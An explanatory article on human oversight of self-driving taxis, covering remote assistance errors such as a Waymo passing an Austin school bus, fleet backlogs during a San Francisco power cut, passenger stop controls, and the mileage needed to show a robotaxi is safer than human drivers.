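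An empty Waymo coming toward a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

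The Waymo had done the right thing before the human replied. It would have obeyed the law if it had waited, without asking anyone, until the stop arms folded away. The argument for human correction relies on the person being right more often than wrong. This case shows that one wrong answer can turn a correct decision into an illegal one, though it doesn't show that remote agents are usually wrong.

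All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, but his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. The assurance is believable for advice the car can check, such as a suggested path where its sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. But the Waymo sent its question about the bus's signals to confirm what its software had detected, and it had no better source for checking the answer.

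The software could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose, for illustration, that it was 80 percent sure the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. In 1,000 encounters like this, the signals are active in 800, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 16 of those. In the other 200, they rightly answer "No" in 196. The car therefore receives 212 "No" answers, of which about one in 13 is wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for a question about a parked lorry, but it is far too high when a child may be crossing and waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute. A car that has stopped for a possible school bus should need stronger evidence than one reply before it moves.

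The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide signals that had been on while several cars passed. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot be to blame.

#### The earlier violations and the recall

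Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and at least a dozen of those violations had a different cause, which the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A new release, widely in use by mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of others on the road. The software then sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus, or was stopping for one, as blocking the bus, and moved the car off to clear the way.

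A driver who understands that a stopped school bus is waiting for children, and cannot leave until they are safe, would not make this mistake. Like driving into a closed lane, it is a failure to recognise why something is happening on the road.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and installed new software between 5 and 17 November. In December the company formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

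The Austin school district was not satisfied. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, its lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo installed the new software gradually, so some of these cars may not have had it yet, but the violations continued after the installation was complete. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

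The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. An NHTSA official asked Waymo by email whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined, according to the district's police chief in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

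This was also an attempt at human correction. People outside the company had seen a repeated error and knew when it was likely to happen again. A pause at those hours would have prevented it regardless of what the software or any agent did, but people outside the company had no power to order one. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests that Waymo could have taken less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars during those hours or using bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses.

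The violation on 12 January came after the recall, as did others on 14 January and 25 March. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes the one in March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

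A new software release may stop cars from moving off by themselves, but it doesn't correct a remote agent who misreads a bus. Five weeks before the January incident, NHTSA had already asked, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what part remote assistance played in decisions to pass a stopped bus. The agency defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving.

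Human drivers do not set a high standard for comparison, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Koopman estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times that of human drivers, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not give the calculation. The comparison is also difficult because Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, while in Atlanta someone has to notice them.

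Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is an improvement on 1.5 violations a week in one city, but it is less convincing because schools were closed for part of the time since March.

### What happens when every car asks at once?

The Austin case involved one wrong answer to one question, but a fleet can also have problems when correct answers arrive too late.

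On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out, a surge in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for replies added to the traffic jams. The city was asking residents to stay at home, and Waymo eventually suspended its service and had the cars park.

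A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. The number of agents a fleet needs, if they work without a break, is

agents = cars × (time per answer ÷ time between requests from each car).

Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each answer takes 30 seconds. All the rates here are assumptions, since Waymo has not published its own.

| Each car asks once every | Agents needed |
|---|---|
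| hour | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 50 |
| 3 minutes | 167 |
| minute | 500 |

If each car normally requests help once an hour and a power cut raises that to once every three minutes, the company needs twenty times as many agents. Even 167 agents would not be quite enough, because requests arrive in bunches.

With only 70 agents, the company can give 140 answers a minute, or one for each of 1,000 cars about every seven minutes. A car that would otherwise need an answer every three minutes therefore spends the other four waiting. At any moment about 580 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped in the queue, many of them presumably in the road. If each answer took twice as long, which is plausible in a gridlocked junction, the company would need twice as many agents.

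The weak point of remote help is that one event can make many cars need it at once. A company can staff its office for an average day because a thousand cars rarely need help at the same time. But a power cut leaves them all needing it together, and a flood, an earthquake or a faulty software release could do the same. In an ordinary city, each car has its own human driver, who can treat a dark traffic signal as a stop sign without asking anyone.

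The example is harsher than San Francisco's power cut probably was. Answering one 30-second request for each of the 7,000 crossings would have taken about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for 70 agents. Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty that day. The requests may have come in a short burst, or each may have taken much longer than 30 seconds. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent repeated requests, or requests about other things, such as police officers directing traffic.

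The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations before Waymo published its own (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). One was that companies' systems rank and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which can make delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A cannot move until car B does, an agent who answers car A first wastes time. Someone has to see the whole jam and decide which car to free first, which is difficult when each request goes separately to whoever is available. Another possibility was that agents did reply, but the cars rejected every suggestion. Letting cars refuse advice protects people from bad suggestions, but a car that refuses a good one can stay stuck in a junction.

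If the power cut had also taken down the mobile phone network, the cars could not have received any advice. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. It may not find one in a jammed street.

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars need remote agents less, rather than to hire more agents. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The change makes sense because waiting for a person had become a hazard, but it also removes a check, so the software has to be better than before at deciding when to cross.

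### Are remote helpers drivers?

Waymo says that its agents give advice and the car decides, since an agent cannot steer, brake or accelerate. In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme at Waymo's request and confirmed that it matched an industry guide's definition of remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about what the agents do, but it cannot settle whether the definition is right, because the industry wrote it. Aurora says that it "led the charge" to create the definitions.

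Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the agents are in effect drivers. An agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving task, even without touching a pedal. Koopman mentions a reported Waymo mishap in which an agent did this. He also objects to Waymo's description of the agent's answer as "just one additional input", because the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one input among many to a computer, and the person pressing it is certainly driving.

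On East Oltorf Street, the agent in Michigan briefly did the most important part of the driving, recognising the bus's signals. The car sent a question, received a one-word answer and acted on it. Waymo could reply that a passenger who says "the light's green" is not a driver either. But the person at the wheel can look up and check, so the comparison works only when the software can check too, as with the cyclist in the suggested path.

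Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo could count as a Level 2 vehicle for the few tens of seconds in which it gets help. The standard allows a vehicle's level to change during a trip, but the agent in Michigan could not take over, as a Level 2 driver must, and could not brake to correct the mistake after the car set off. The agent therefore had less control than a supervising driver, although "adviser" understates the effect of the agent's answer.

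The label matters to lawmakers, who attach licences and liability to it. For safety, Koopman says the more important question is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing how often the software follows the assistants' advice, and how often it is right to reject it. Markey asked companies what proportion of sessions changed a vehicle's driving plan, but none told him.

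Smith proposes a test based on what the car does while it waits for a reply. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would class it as Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car is relying on a person to resolve the situation. By that test, the cars that sat in San Francisco's junctions waiting for a reply had a human fallback, but that person was busy with other cars.

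## What can a passenger do, and how much control should a passenger have?

A remote agent may need several seconds to find out what is happening around a car, while a passenger who is awake can look out of the window. How much that helps depends on what the car lets the passenger do.

Passengers in a self-driving car can ask it to stop, talk to an employee and, in a Cybercab, end the trip by opening a door. They can't drive a Cybercab, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. News reports often suggest that passengers can do nothing at all. When Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets in September 2026, Condon (2026) wrote in *A Storm of Cybercabs* that the cars give passengers "no way to take control in an emergency". That is true of driving, but not of the smaller ways passengers can intervene.

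### What do the buttons do?

Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describe these controls:

| Car | What the rider does | What happens | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Taps "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe place to stop, unless the rider cancels | When it finds one |
| Zoox | Taps "Pull Over" on the screen | Support speaks to the rider to confirm, then the car pulls over | When conditions are safe, possibly not at once |
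| Zoox | Presses the overhead Emergency Call Button | Zoox Support answers, and can have the car pull over or alert first responders | After a possible "brief delay" |
| Cybercab | Taps "Pull Over" or presses STOP on the ceiling | The car stops at the side of the road | As soon as safely possible, but later on a highway |
| Cybercab | Pulls the door lever all the way up | The car stops in its lane | As soon as safely possible, though at high speed it may pull over instead |

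In every row the software still does the driving, and it usually chooses where to stop. Suppose a car on a 25 mph street finds a free stretch of kerb 200 metres ahead. It would take about 20 seconds to get there and stop gently. It could stop in under two seconds by braking hard in its lane, but it might then be in somebody's way.

The Cybercab's STOP button makes the same request as the touchscreen, although its name suggests an emergency brake. Tesla's guide is confusing about when to use it. One page reserves the button for emergencies, while another lists it among the ways to end a ride when the situation is "not immediately dangerous". For imminent danger, Tesla tells riders to pull the door lever, which they must pull firmly and all the way because a light pull does not stop the ride. A frightened passenger who has not read the guide is unlikely to guess this.

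*Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), by an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, proposes something simpler. Every commercial robotaxi should have an emergency stop that passengers can always reach. When a passenger uses it, the car should look for a place to stop out of traffic. If none is immediately available, it should make a controlled stop in its lane, where it could stay until the operator lets it resume. The car should also respond at once, for instance by slowing down, so that the passenger knows the command has worked. Of the controls in the table, only the Cybercab's door lever is clearly described as stopping the car in its lane, and Tesla warns that misusing it could cause an accident.

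Even an ideal stop button would rarely prevent an imminent collision, because a passenger, like a remote agent, would usually react too late. The software should already have braked by the time the passenger reaches the button on the ceiling. The button is useful mainly for problems that last more than a few seconds, such as a fire in the cabin or a car that keeps driving after a crash.

Tesla designed its taxis to stop in their lane when they detect a collision, but in *Get Support With Robotaxi* it tells riders to tap "Pull Over" if the car is still moving after a collision. Zoox asks riders to be "observant" and to report close calls, unexpected behaviour and any contact with another object. Both companies therefore use passengers as a modest backup for crashes that the software may miss.

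### Why can't a passenger use the steering wheel?

Many robotaxis still have a steering wheel, but passengers can't use it to drive. Waymo tells riders that everything except the screens and the seat and window controls is "off-limits". In Waymos booked through Uber in Austin, the ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or sits in the driver's seat, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*. Tesla North's *Don't Touch the Wheel* (2026) describes a video from one of Tesla's first unsupervised taxi rides in Austin, in which a passenger tugged the wheel while the car was moving. The screen displayed a warning not to touch it, and the wheel gave him no control.

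Removing the steering wheel therefore takes away very little that a robotaxi passenger could have used. It also means the car doesn't need a driver's seat. Zoox's car has four seats, looks the same from either end and can drive in either direction without turning around. Amazon, which owns Zoox, says the company built the car for the experience of its riders.

Removing the steering wheel most hurts the people who have to move a stranded car. Yakimchuk's *Would You Trust a Car With No Steering Wheel?* describes a wildfire near Redwood City, California, during which police closed part of Interstate 280 and told drivers to turn around and leave the wrong way down the freeway. A Waymo stopped instead, and remote assistance could not solve the problem. After about 30 minutes, a police officer got in and drove the car away. A passenger could have understood the officers' instructions, but would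 have had no approved way to make the car follow them.

The officer could not have done the same in a Cybercab. Instead of a steering wheel, it has a virtual joystick on the touchscreen, which first responders can use after calling Tesla and showing a badge, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Two riders found the joystick on their screens within days of the launch, but neither could move the car with it. Locking the joystick keeps passengers from driving, but it also means that a police officer who needs to clear a road in a hurry has to call Tesla first.

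### What happened when riders wanted control?

A stop command is little help to a passenger who still needs to reach a destination. In a video that spread widely in January 2025, Mike Johns, a Waymo passenger in Arizona, filmed his car circling a car park while he talked to a support agent and worried about missing a flight. Pulling over would have ended the circling but left him in the car park. Waymo said the car took him to his destination after a delay of about five minutes, and that a software update had fixed the fault.

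The same gap is more frightening when the danger is outside the car. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo and asked for her phone number. The car would not drive at them, so she was stuck until they moved. Other riders had similar experiences. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that, according to Waymo, riders can contact 911 through its app, speak to support at any time, and change their destination or add a stop. Changing the destination is useful to a rider who is being followed, but not to one whose car is blocked.

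Waymo told riders on a 2024 safety page that after a call for help, the car might stay where it was until the police arrived and might speak to bystanders through an external speaker. Staying put makes the car easy for police to find, but it also keeps the passenger near anyone threatening them.

A human taxi driver could try to reverse, edge around the men or sound the horn, but would have to judge how boldly to move to get free without injuring anyone. A passenger with a steering wheel might get away, or might run over a man who was only being a nuisance. If riders had a "leave now" button instead, the software would still have to decide how close to the men it could safely drive.

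Sometimes the company running the car ends a trip that the rider wants to continue. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped short of its destination, and support told the passenger, Sam Schwartz, to find another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". Waymo said its operations team had learned of a planned protest, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?*. Waymo may have been right to avoid the protest, but it had the power to override the trip and the passenger did not.

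Riders whose car breaks down depend on somebody reaching them. Waymo has said that its roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and drive them the rest of the way. That is a good plan for a single breakdown, but a roadside team is unlikely to reach dozens of cars that quickly. After San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, more than 60 Waymos needed someone to move them, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

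### Who helps a rider who is asleep?

Ditto Kasendar took a six-minute Waymo ride home from a birthday party in Los Angeles and fell asleep. A remote agent tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

Emergency crews in Austin call such passengers "sleepers". Transport Topics reports that the city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, nearly five a week. Both figures come without a number of rides, so they don't show how often passengers fall asleep, and the companies publish no statistics on this.

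If the agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 percent of the calls end with a trip to hospital. At that rate, about three of the 99 calls would have led to a hospital trip, and most of the other 96 passengers would just have needed waking, which a taxi driver could have done by shaking them. Smith, the legal scholar, told the outlet that local governments are subsidising the industry by taking on such work.

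A few sleeping passengers need a hospital, and on camera they can look the same as those who are only drunk or tired, so it would be a mistake to assume that every sleeper is fine. Better sensors could help by showing the agent whether a passenger is breathing normally. Until cars have them, the fire service is the fallback for a passenger who does not respond.

In an emergency, passengers who are awake have to reach the right person. Zoox warns that its Emergency Call Button connects to the company's support staff and "does not contact 911". Using the button therefore adds a step to getting medical help, although the staff can have the car pull over while they call an ambulance. Tesla tells riders to call 911 themselves for emergencies other than a collision. Waymo's app has a 911 button that also alerts its support team.

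It is hard to know how well these lines work. Safety campaigners complained in September 2026 that operators' emergency hotlines often fail, and saw this as a reason to give passengers their own emergency controls. Passengers would need to know how long callers wait to reach a person when many riders may be calling at once, such as during a city-wide power cut.

Passengers sometimes don't need to call for help because the car's own monitoring detects a problem. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote agent called her and contacted 911. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver does not know what to do. That could be true of a birth, where a trained agent may stay calmer than a driver. The argument is less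 convincing for a passenger who has stopped breathing and needs physical help.

### The case for a passenger override

One argument for giving passengers an override is about consent. People who take a robotaxi accept some risk based on what they know when they get in. If the car then starts driving erratically, they face a risk they didn't agree to. Patients can withdraw their consent to medical treatment partway through, and passengers should likewise be able to stop the car and end the ride.

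Consent matters more because many people are uneasy about these cars. In a February 2026 Pew survey reported by Condon, seven in ten American adults were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 7 percent were extremely or very comfortable. This suggests that many first-time riders will want a way to get out, though the reported answers do not show whether a stop button would reassure anyone.

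A passenger can accept risks to themselves, but not on behalf of the cyclist in the next lane. The argument from consent supports a right to leave the car at a reasonably safe place. It gives much weaker support to a right to steer, because an untrained or panicking passenger would endanger people who had not agreed to the risk.

A related argument is based on personal autonomy. Adults usually decide where they go and when to stop, and most would resent a taxi driver who ignored a request to pull over. A robotaxi should respect the same choices, which is a good reason to let riders change their destination and to give them a button that makes the car pull over promptly. It doesn't require a steering wheel, since passengers in ordinary taxis don't have one either. Those passengers can, however, explain themselves to a driver. Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*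 (2026) reports that riders in Waymo's newer Ojai cars can ask Google's voice assistant to pull over, which restores a small part of that ability.

The strongest practical argument for passenger control is that passengers can notice emergencies the car misses. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium gives the examples of a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, a collapsing bridge and an earthquake. A passenger may also feel the first signs of a heart attack, which no outward-facing sensor can detect.

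A rider may know there is an emergency without knowing what the car should do. A rider with chest pain may be better off going straight to a hospital, or waiting for an ambulance at an address the crew can find, than stopping at a random point on the road. An "I need medical help" command would serve that rider better than a stop command, because it would alert a trained person who could choose between the hospital and the ambulance. If there is a fire in the cabin, the rider needs to get out quickly, so the car should stop without waiting for anyone's approval.

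### The case against

Many passengers are unfit to use an override. Some are asleep or drunk, and may have taken a taxi for that reason. Others are children. Tesla bars those under 13 from the Cybercab, while Zoox's manual gives parents instructions for booster seats. In Dubai, a child under 16 needs an adult in the car, according to Yakimchuk. Age limits don't ensure that passengers can be trusted with a steering wheel. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from a Waymo when the company disabled the car and alerted the police.

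Well-meaning passengers also make mistakes. The accessibility company Evinced describes a Zoox ride in Las Vegas with Lucy Greco, who is blind. The only Braille label in the cabin was on the emergency call button, and she accidentally placed a call by touching it lightly as she read. The call did no harm, but if the button had stopped the car immediately, the same mistake could have been dangerous.

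The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests making the button harder to press, using warning labels, careful placement or a control that takes two separate movements. It also asks designers to consider that these measures could prevent a passenger with weak hands or limited reach from using the button. In Greco's case, putting the Braille beside the button would have been a better solution.

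Some riders will press the stop button as a joke or to cause trouble. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* warns participants in the German company's test service that they may be excluded for misusing its red SOS/Stop button. This should discourage customers with an account to lose, but it will not stop someone determined to do harm. A passenger attacking another could also use a stop command to keep the car in a deserted street, or cancel the victim's stop command. The consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop.

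Unnecessary stops could easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose passengers make an unnecessary emergency stop on one ride in 10,000 and a useful one on one ride in 100,000. Waymo's half a million weekly rides would then include 50 unnecessary stops and five useful ones. The button would make people safer overall only if a useful stop prevented more than ten times as much harm as an unnecessary one caused. That is likely on a quiet street, where an unnecessary stop causes a delay of a few minutes, but less likely in the middle lane of a motorway, where one could kill several people.

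This is a good reason to make the command depend on the road, as Tesla does by letting a Cybercab at high speed pull over instead of stopping in its lane. It does little to justify giving passengers no command at all.

### A stop command or a steering wheel?

A passenger can use a stop command without a licence or any skill beyond finding the button, because the software watches the traffic and carries out the manoeuvre. A passenger who takes over with a steering wheel has to do all the driving, starting from the car's current speed and position. Trained drivers who have looked away need several seconds to take over well, and a robotaxi passenger may be in the back seat, may never have driven, and has no reason to have been watching the road.

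People who cannot drive have the most to gain from a car that needs no driver. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals, years before the company sold rides to the public. Waymo's *Accessibility features* include spoken and vibrating directions to the car and a chime that helps riders find it. If every robotaxi needed a passenger who could take the wheel, these riders would have to bring a driver, and the car would lose much of its purpose. Giving passengers a stop command instead would exclude hardly anyone, as long as they can find and operate it.

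A wheel would still allow someone to move a car away from danger when the software could not continue, which a stop command cannot do. The fairest way to keep that ability is to reserve it for people who can use it, such as the police officer who did so near Redwood City. An optional wheel that unlocked only for a sober, licensed passenger in a stationary car might also work in theory. The company would have to check all three conditions, and the passenger would have to drive out of a situation that the software could not handle.

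The stop command relies on the same system that is already driving the car. When a passenger presses STOP in Tesla's Cybercab, which the *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* classes as Level 4, that system looks for a place to stop and drives there. If it has misunderstood the scene, it may also choose a bad place to stop, and if it has frozen, it may not respond. The door release is mechanical, but according to Tesla, the car still has to stop itself once the door opens. A better emergency stop would trigger the backup brakes directly if the main software failed to respond within a second or so.

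### Are lifts and driverless trains a precedent?

People already trust machines that carry them with nobody at the controls. Push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves existed by the early twentieth century, though many buildings kept attendants for decades. Driverless metros have carried the public since the 1980s. Passengers in both can call for help and sometimes request a stop, but they have no way to drive.

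Both industries have also learned to limit how passengers can stop a lift or train. Many older lifts had a switch that let any passenger stop the lift between floors. In many newer American lifts, the switch needs a key, and passengers get an alarm and a phone instead. If someone pulls the alarm in a tunnel, many metro trains continue to the next platform, because passengers can get out and firefighters can get in there. The same reasoning applies when a Cybercab leaves a highway lane before stopping.

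The comparison is weaker on how safe it is to stop. A stationary lift has no other lift coming up the shaft behind it, and a metro's signals hold back the next train, but a car that stops in traffic relies on each approaching driver to notice it. Lifts also have brakes that grip the guide rails if the cabin descends too fast, whatever the control system is doing, so preventing a fall does not depend on a passenger pressing a button.

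The history of lifts also does not show that car passengers can safely do without someone to steer. A lift runs on rails, so it needs no steering, and it never has to work out whether people standing in front of it are about to move.

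## How reliable must the car be before the human is removed, and has any car shown it?

Lifts had brakes that could stop a fall long before they ran without attendants. No single device protects a car in traffic in the same way, so a company that wants to remove the driver has to show that the whole system is reliable enough. People use different standards for "enough", and a car can meet one while failing another.

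### Four possible standards

Under the lowest standard in common use, the *average driver*, a company may remove the human once the car crashes less often per mile than people do in the same places. The comparison uses police reports and official traffic estimates. Once the car meets this standard, each trip it takes over from a person should reduce harm. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, point out that this compares the car with how people actually drive, which is worse than they could drive.

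Suppose drunk and distracted people drive 10 percent of all miles and have half of all crashes. Everyone else then crashes at about 56 percent of the average rate, because they have half the crashes on 90 percent of the miles. A car that is 30 percent safer than average crashes at 70 percent of the average rate, so a sober, attentive driver who switched to it would add to the risk on the road.

The *sober and attentive driver* is a stricter standard, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for it. Waymo tests its software against the simulated NIEON driver instead.

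A third standard is that the car should cause *no new kinds of harm*. Human drivers rarely block a fire engine for several minutes or drag someone along the road without noticing. People protect themselves from ordinary bad drivers with habits such as waiting for eye contact before crossing, but those habits may not work against an unfamiliar failure. Cars in a fleet also run much the same software, so one fault can appear in many cars on the same day. But a strict version of this standard would block many good inventions. Early airbags, for example, killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived, while saving far more people. A more workable version would set a separate limit for each new harm, so that a company could not offset blocked ambulances with fewer minor crashes.

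The last standard is that the car should be *as safe as can reasonably be achieved*. The company has to fix any known fault that is easy to fix, even if the car is already safer than human drivers. A Waymo that waits behind a stopped school bus loses perhaps a minute, so a good overall crash record doesn't excuse passing the bus. Waymo's own test is similar. According to its safety data page, the comparison with human drivers does not establish that the car is "safe enough". Waymo argues that the car is safe enough in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The weakness is that the company sets the pass mark, and outsiders mostly see the results after the cars are on the road.

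### Should companies wait for a better car?

Human drivers go on killing people while a company waits for its cars to meet whichever standard it has chosen. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a model to compare releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the study, releasing them earlier prevented more harm.

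A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars could take over a tenth of its driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year. If engineers will have a car that is 90 percent safer in ten years whether or not the first car is used, waiting for it would mean 4,000 more deaths with no safety benefit. Using the first car might even bring the better one sooner, because engineers would learn from its driving.

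Critics can dispute the words "either way", because the RAND argument depends partly on how the public reacts to the first deaths. The better car would save 3,600 lives a year, so if an early launch caused a scandal that delayed that car by just over a year, the launch would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise collision in San Francisco were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

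Other critics reject the choice between launching and waiting, arguing that a city can make its streets safer in other ways in the meantime. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that Waymo has not made its cities safer, citing a rise in San Francisco traffic injuries from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. The article gives the increase as 2.6 percent, but it is 0.4 percent. This is weak evidence against Waymo, because chance alone can move a yearly count of that size by about 100 in either direction, which could easily hide the effect of a fleet that does a few percent of the city's driving. Waymo replies that cities don't have to choose between its cars and other safety measures, because private investors pay for the cars.

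The argument for an early launch is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on knowing whether a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver, and finding out takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How much driving proves how much?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can go a long time without one by luck. Suppose a car's true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually ask which rate would produce such a clean record only 5 percent of the time, and treat that as the highest plausible rate:

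e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. With one death, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles, and with two, to about 525 million.

Less serious crashes are more common, so it takes less time to measure how often they happen. The table applies the same rule to four outcomes. The last column assumes the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, about what Waymo was driving in June 2026.

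| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million | 14 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |

The first rate is national, and the others are Waymo's estimates for human drivers where its cars operate. Any large fleet will have injury crashes, but its operator can compare their number with the number human drivers would have had.

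Using injuries as a guide to deaths assumes that a car with fewer injuries will also have fewer deaths. This is usually reasonable, because the same mistakes cause both. The assumption could be wrong for software that avoids nearly all ordinary crashes but occasionally makes a catastrophic error, such as driving at speed into a closed motorway lane where people are working.

Proving a small improvement takes far longer than proving a large one. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root. If human drivers would have caused 270 deaths, a car that is 10 percent safer prevents 27 of them, barely enough to distinguish from chance (1.645 × √270 ≈ 27). At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, reaching that count takes more than 22 billion miles, or about a century of driving at Waymo's pace. Nobody could therefore identify the slightly safer car in the RAND argument from its deaths.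 Injury crashes could reveal a 10 percent improvement in about 70 million miles, but by then the main uncertainty would be the human injury-crash rate, since about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

#### Does an update restart the count?

All these calculations treat the fleet as one driver of constant skill, but companies regularly change their software, and a new version may be better or worse. Waymo's fleet had already built up a long record when a 2025 release introduced the fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses.

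If a company's cars drive 4 million miles a week and it replaces their software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths over that distance, so a version's record of no deaths is almost no evidence of its safety. Human drivers would also have about 90 injury crashes, enough to detect a large change.

Pooling all the miles, as Waymo does, can hide such a change. If a bad release doubled the number of injury crashes in those six weeks, from about 16 to 32, adding them to the record of the previous 271 million miles would lower the fleet's advantage over human drivers only from 82 percent to 81 percent. Waymo defends pooling by arguing that smaller samples give less certain results and that researchers also group several manufacturers when they study emergency braking. Recent miles also make up most of Waymo's total because its fleet has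 grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall benefit of Waymo's cars, but it can't show that this month's software is safe. For that, the company relies on tests before each release.

### What has Waymo shown?

In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Markey that in 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The newest figures, which Waymo announced on 24 September, cover 271.3 million miles through the end of June. Of those, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

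| Outcome | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | −95% |
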